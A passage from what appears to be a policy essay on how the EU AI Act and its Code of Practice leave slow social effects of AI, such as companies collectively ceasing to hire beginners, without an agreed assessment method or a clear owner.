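The European rules have the widest scope. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to "society as a whole". The Code of Practice requires developers to assess four dangers in every case: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They should also look for other risks in areas such as economic security, democratic processes and the concentration of power. A developer that identifies a slow social effect could therefore have to assess it, but would have no agreed method for doing so. Ziosi and colleagues note that harms such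 as discrimination are hard to estimate even in words, and that developers lack specific guidance on presenting uncertain estimates.

Another part of the AI Act regulates particular uses, including hiring and marking exams. It requires suppliers to check whether a recruitment tool is accurate and whether it discriminates. A tool could pass both checks at every company that bought it, even if those companies collectively stopped hiring beginners.

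Some of this gap is reasonable. A developer can block dangerous answers, but it cannot redesign apprenticeships, and it would be strange to hold back a model because it made accountants more productive. But the gap also allows everyone to leave these effects to someone else. Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* argues that AI companies map the risks of their technologies with surprising diligence, but that differences between their safety and compliance frameworks show how they choose which risks to prioritise. Governments collect some evidence on slow effects through employment surveys and school results, but none of the rules in the table specifies which results should lead them to act.
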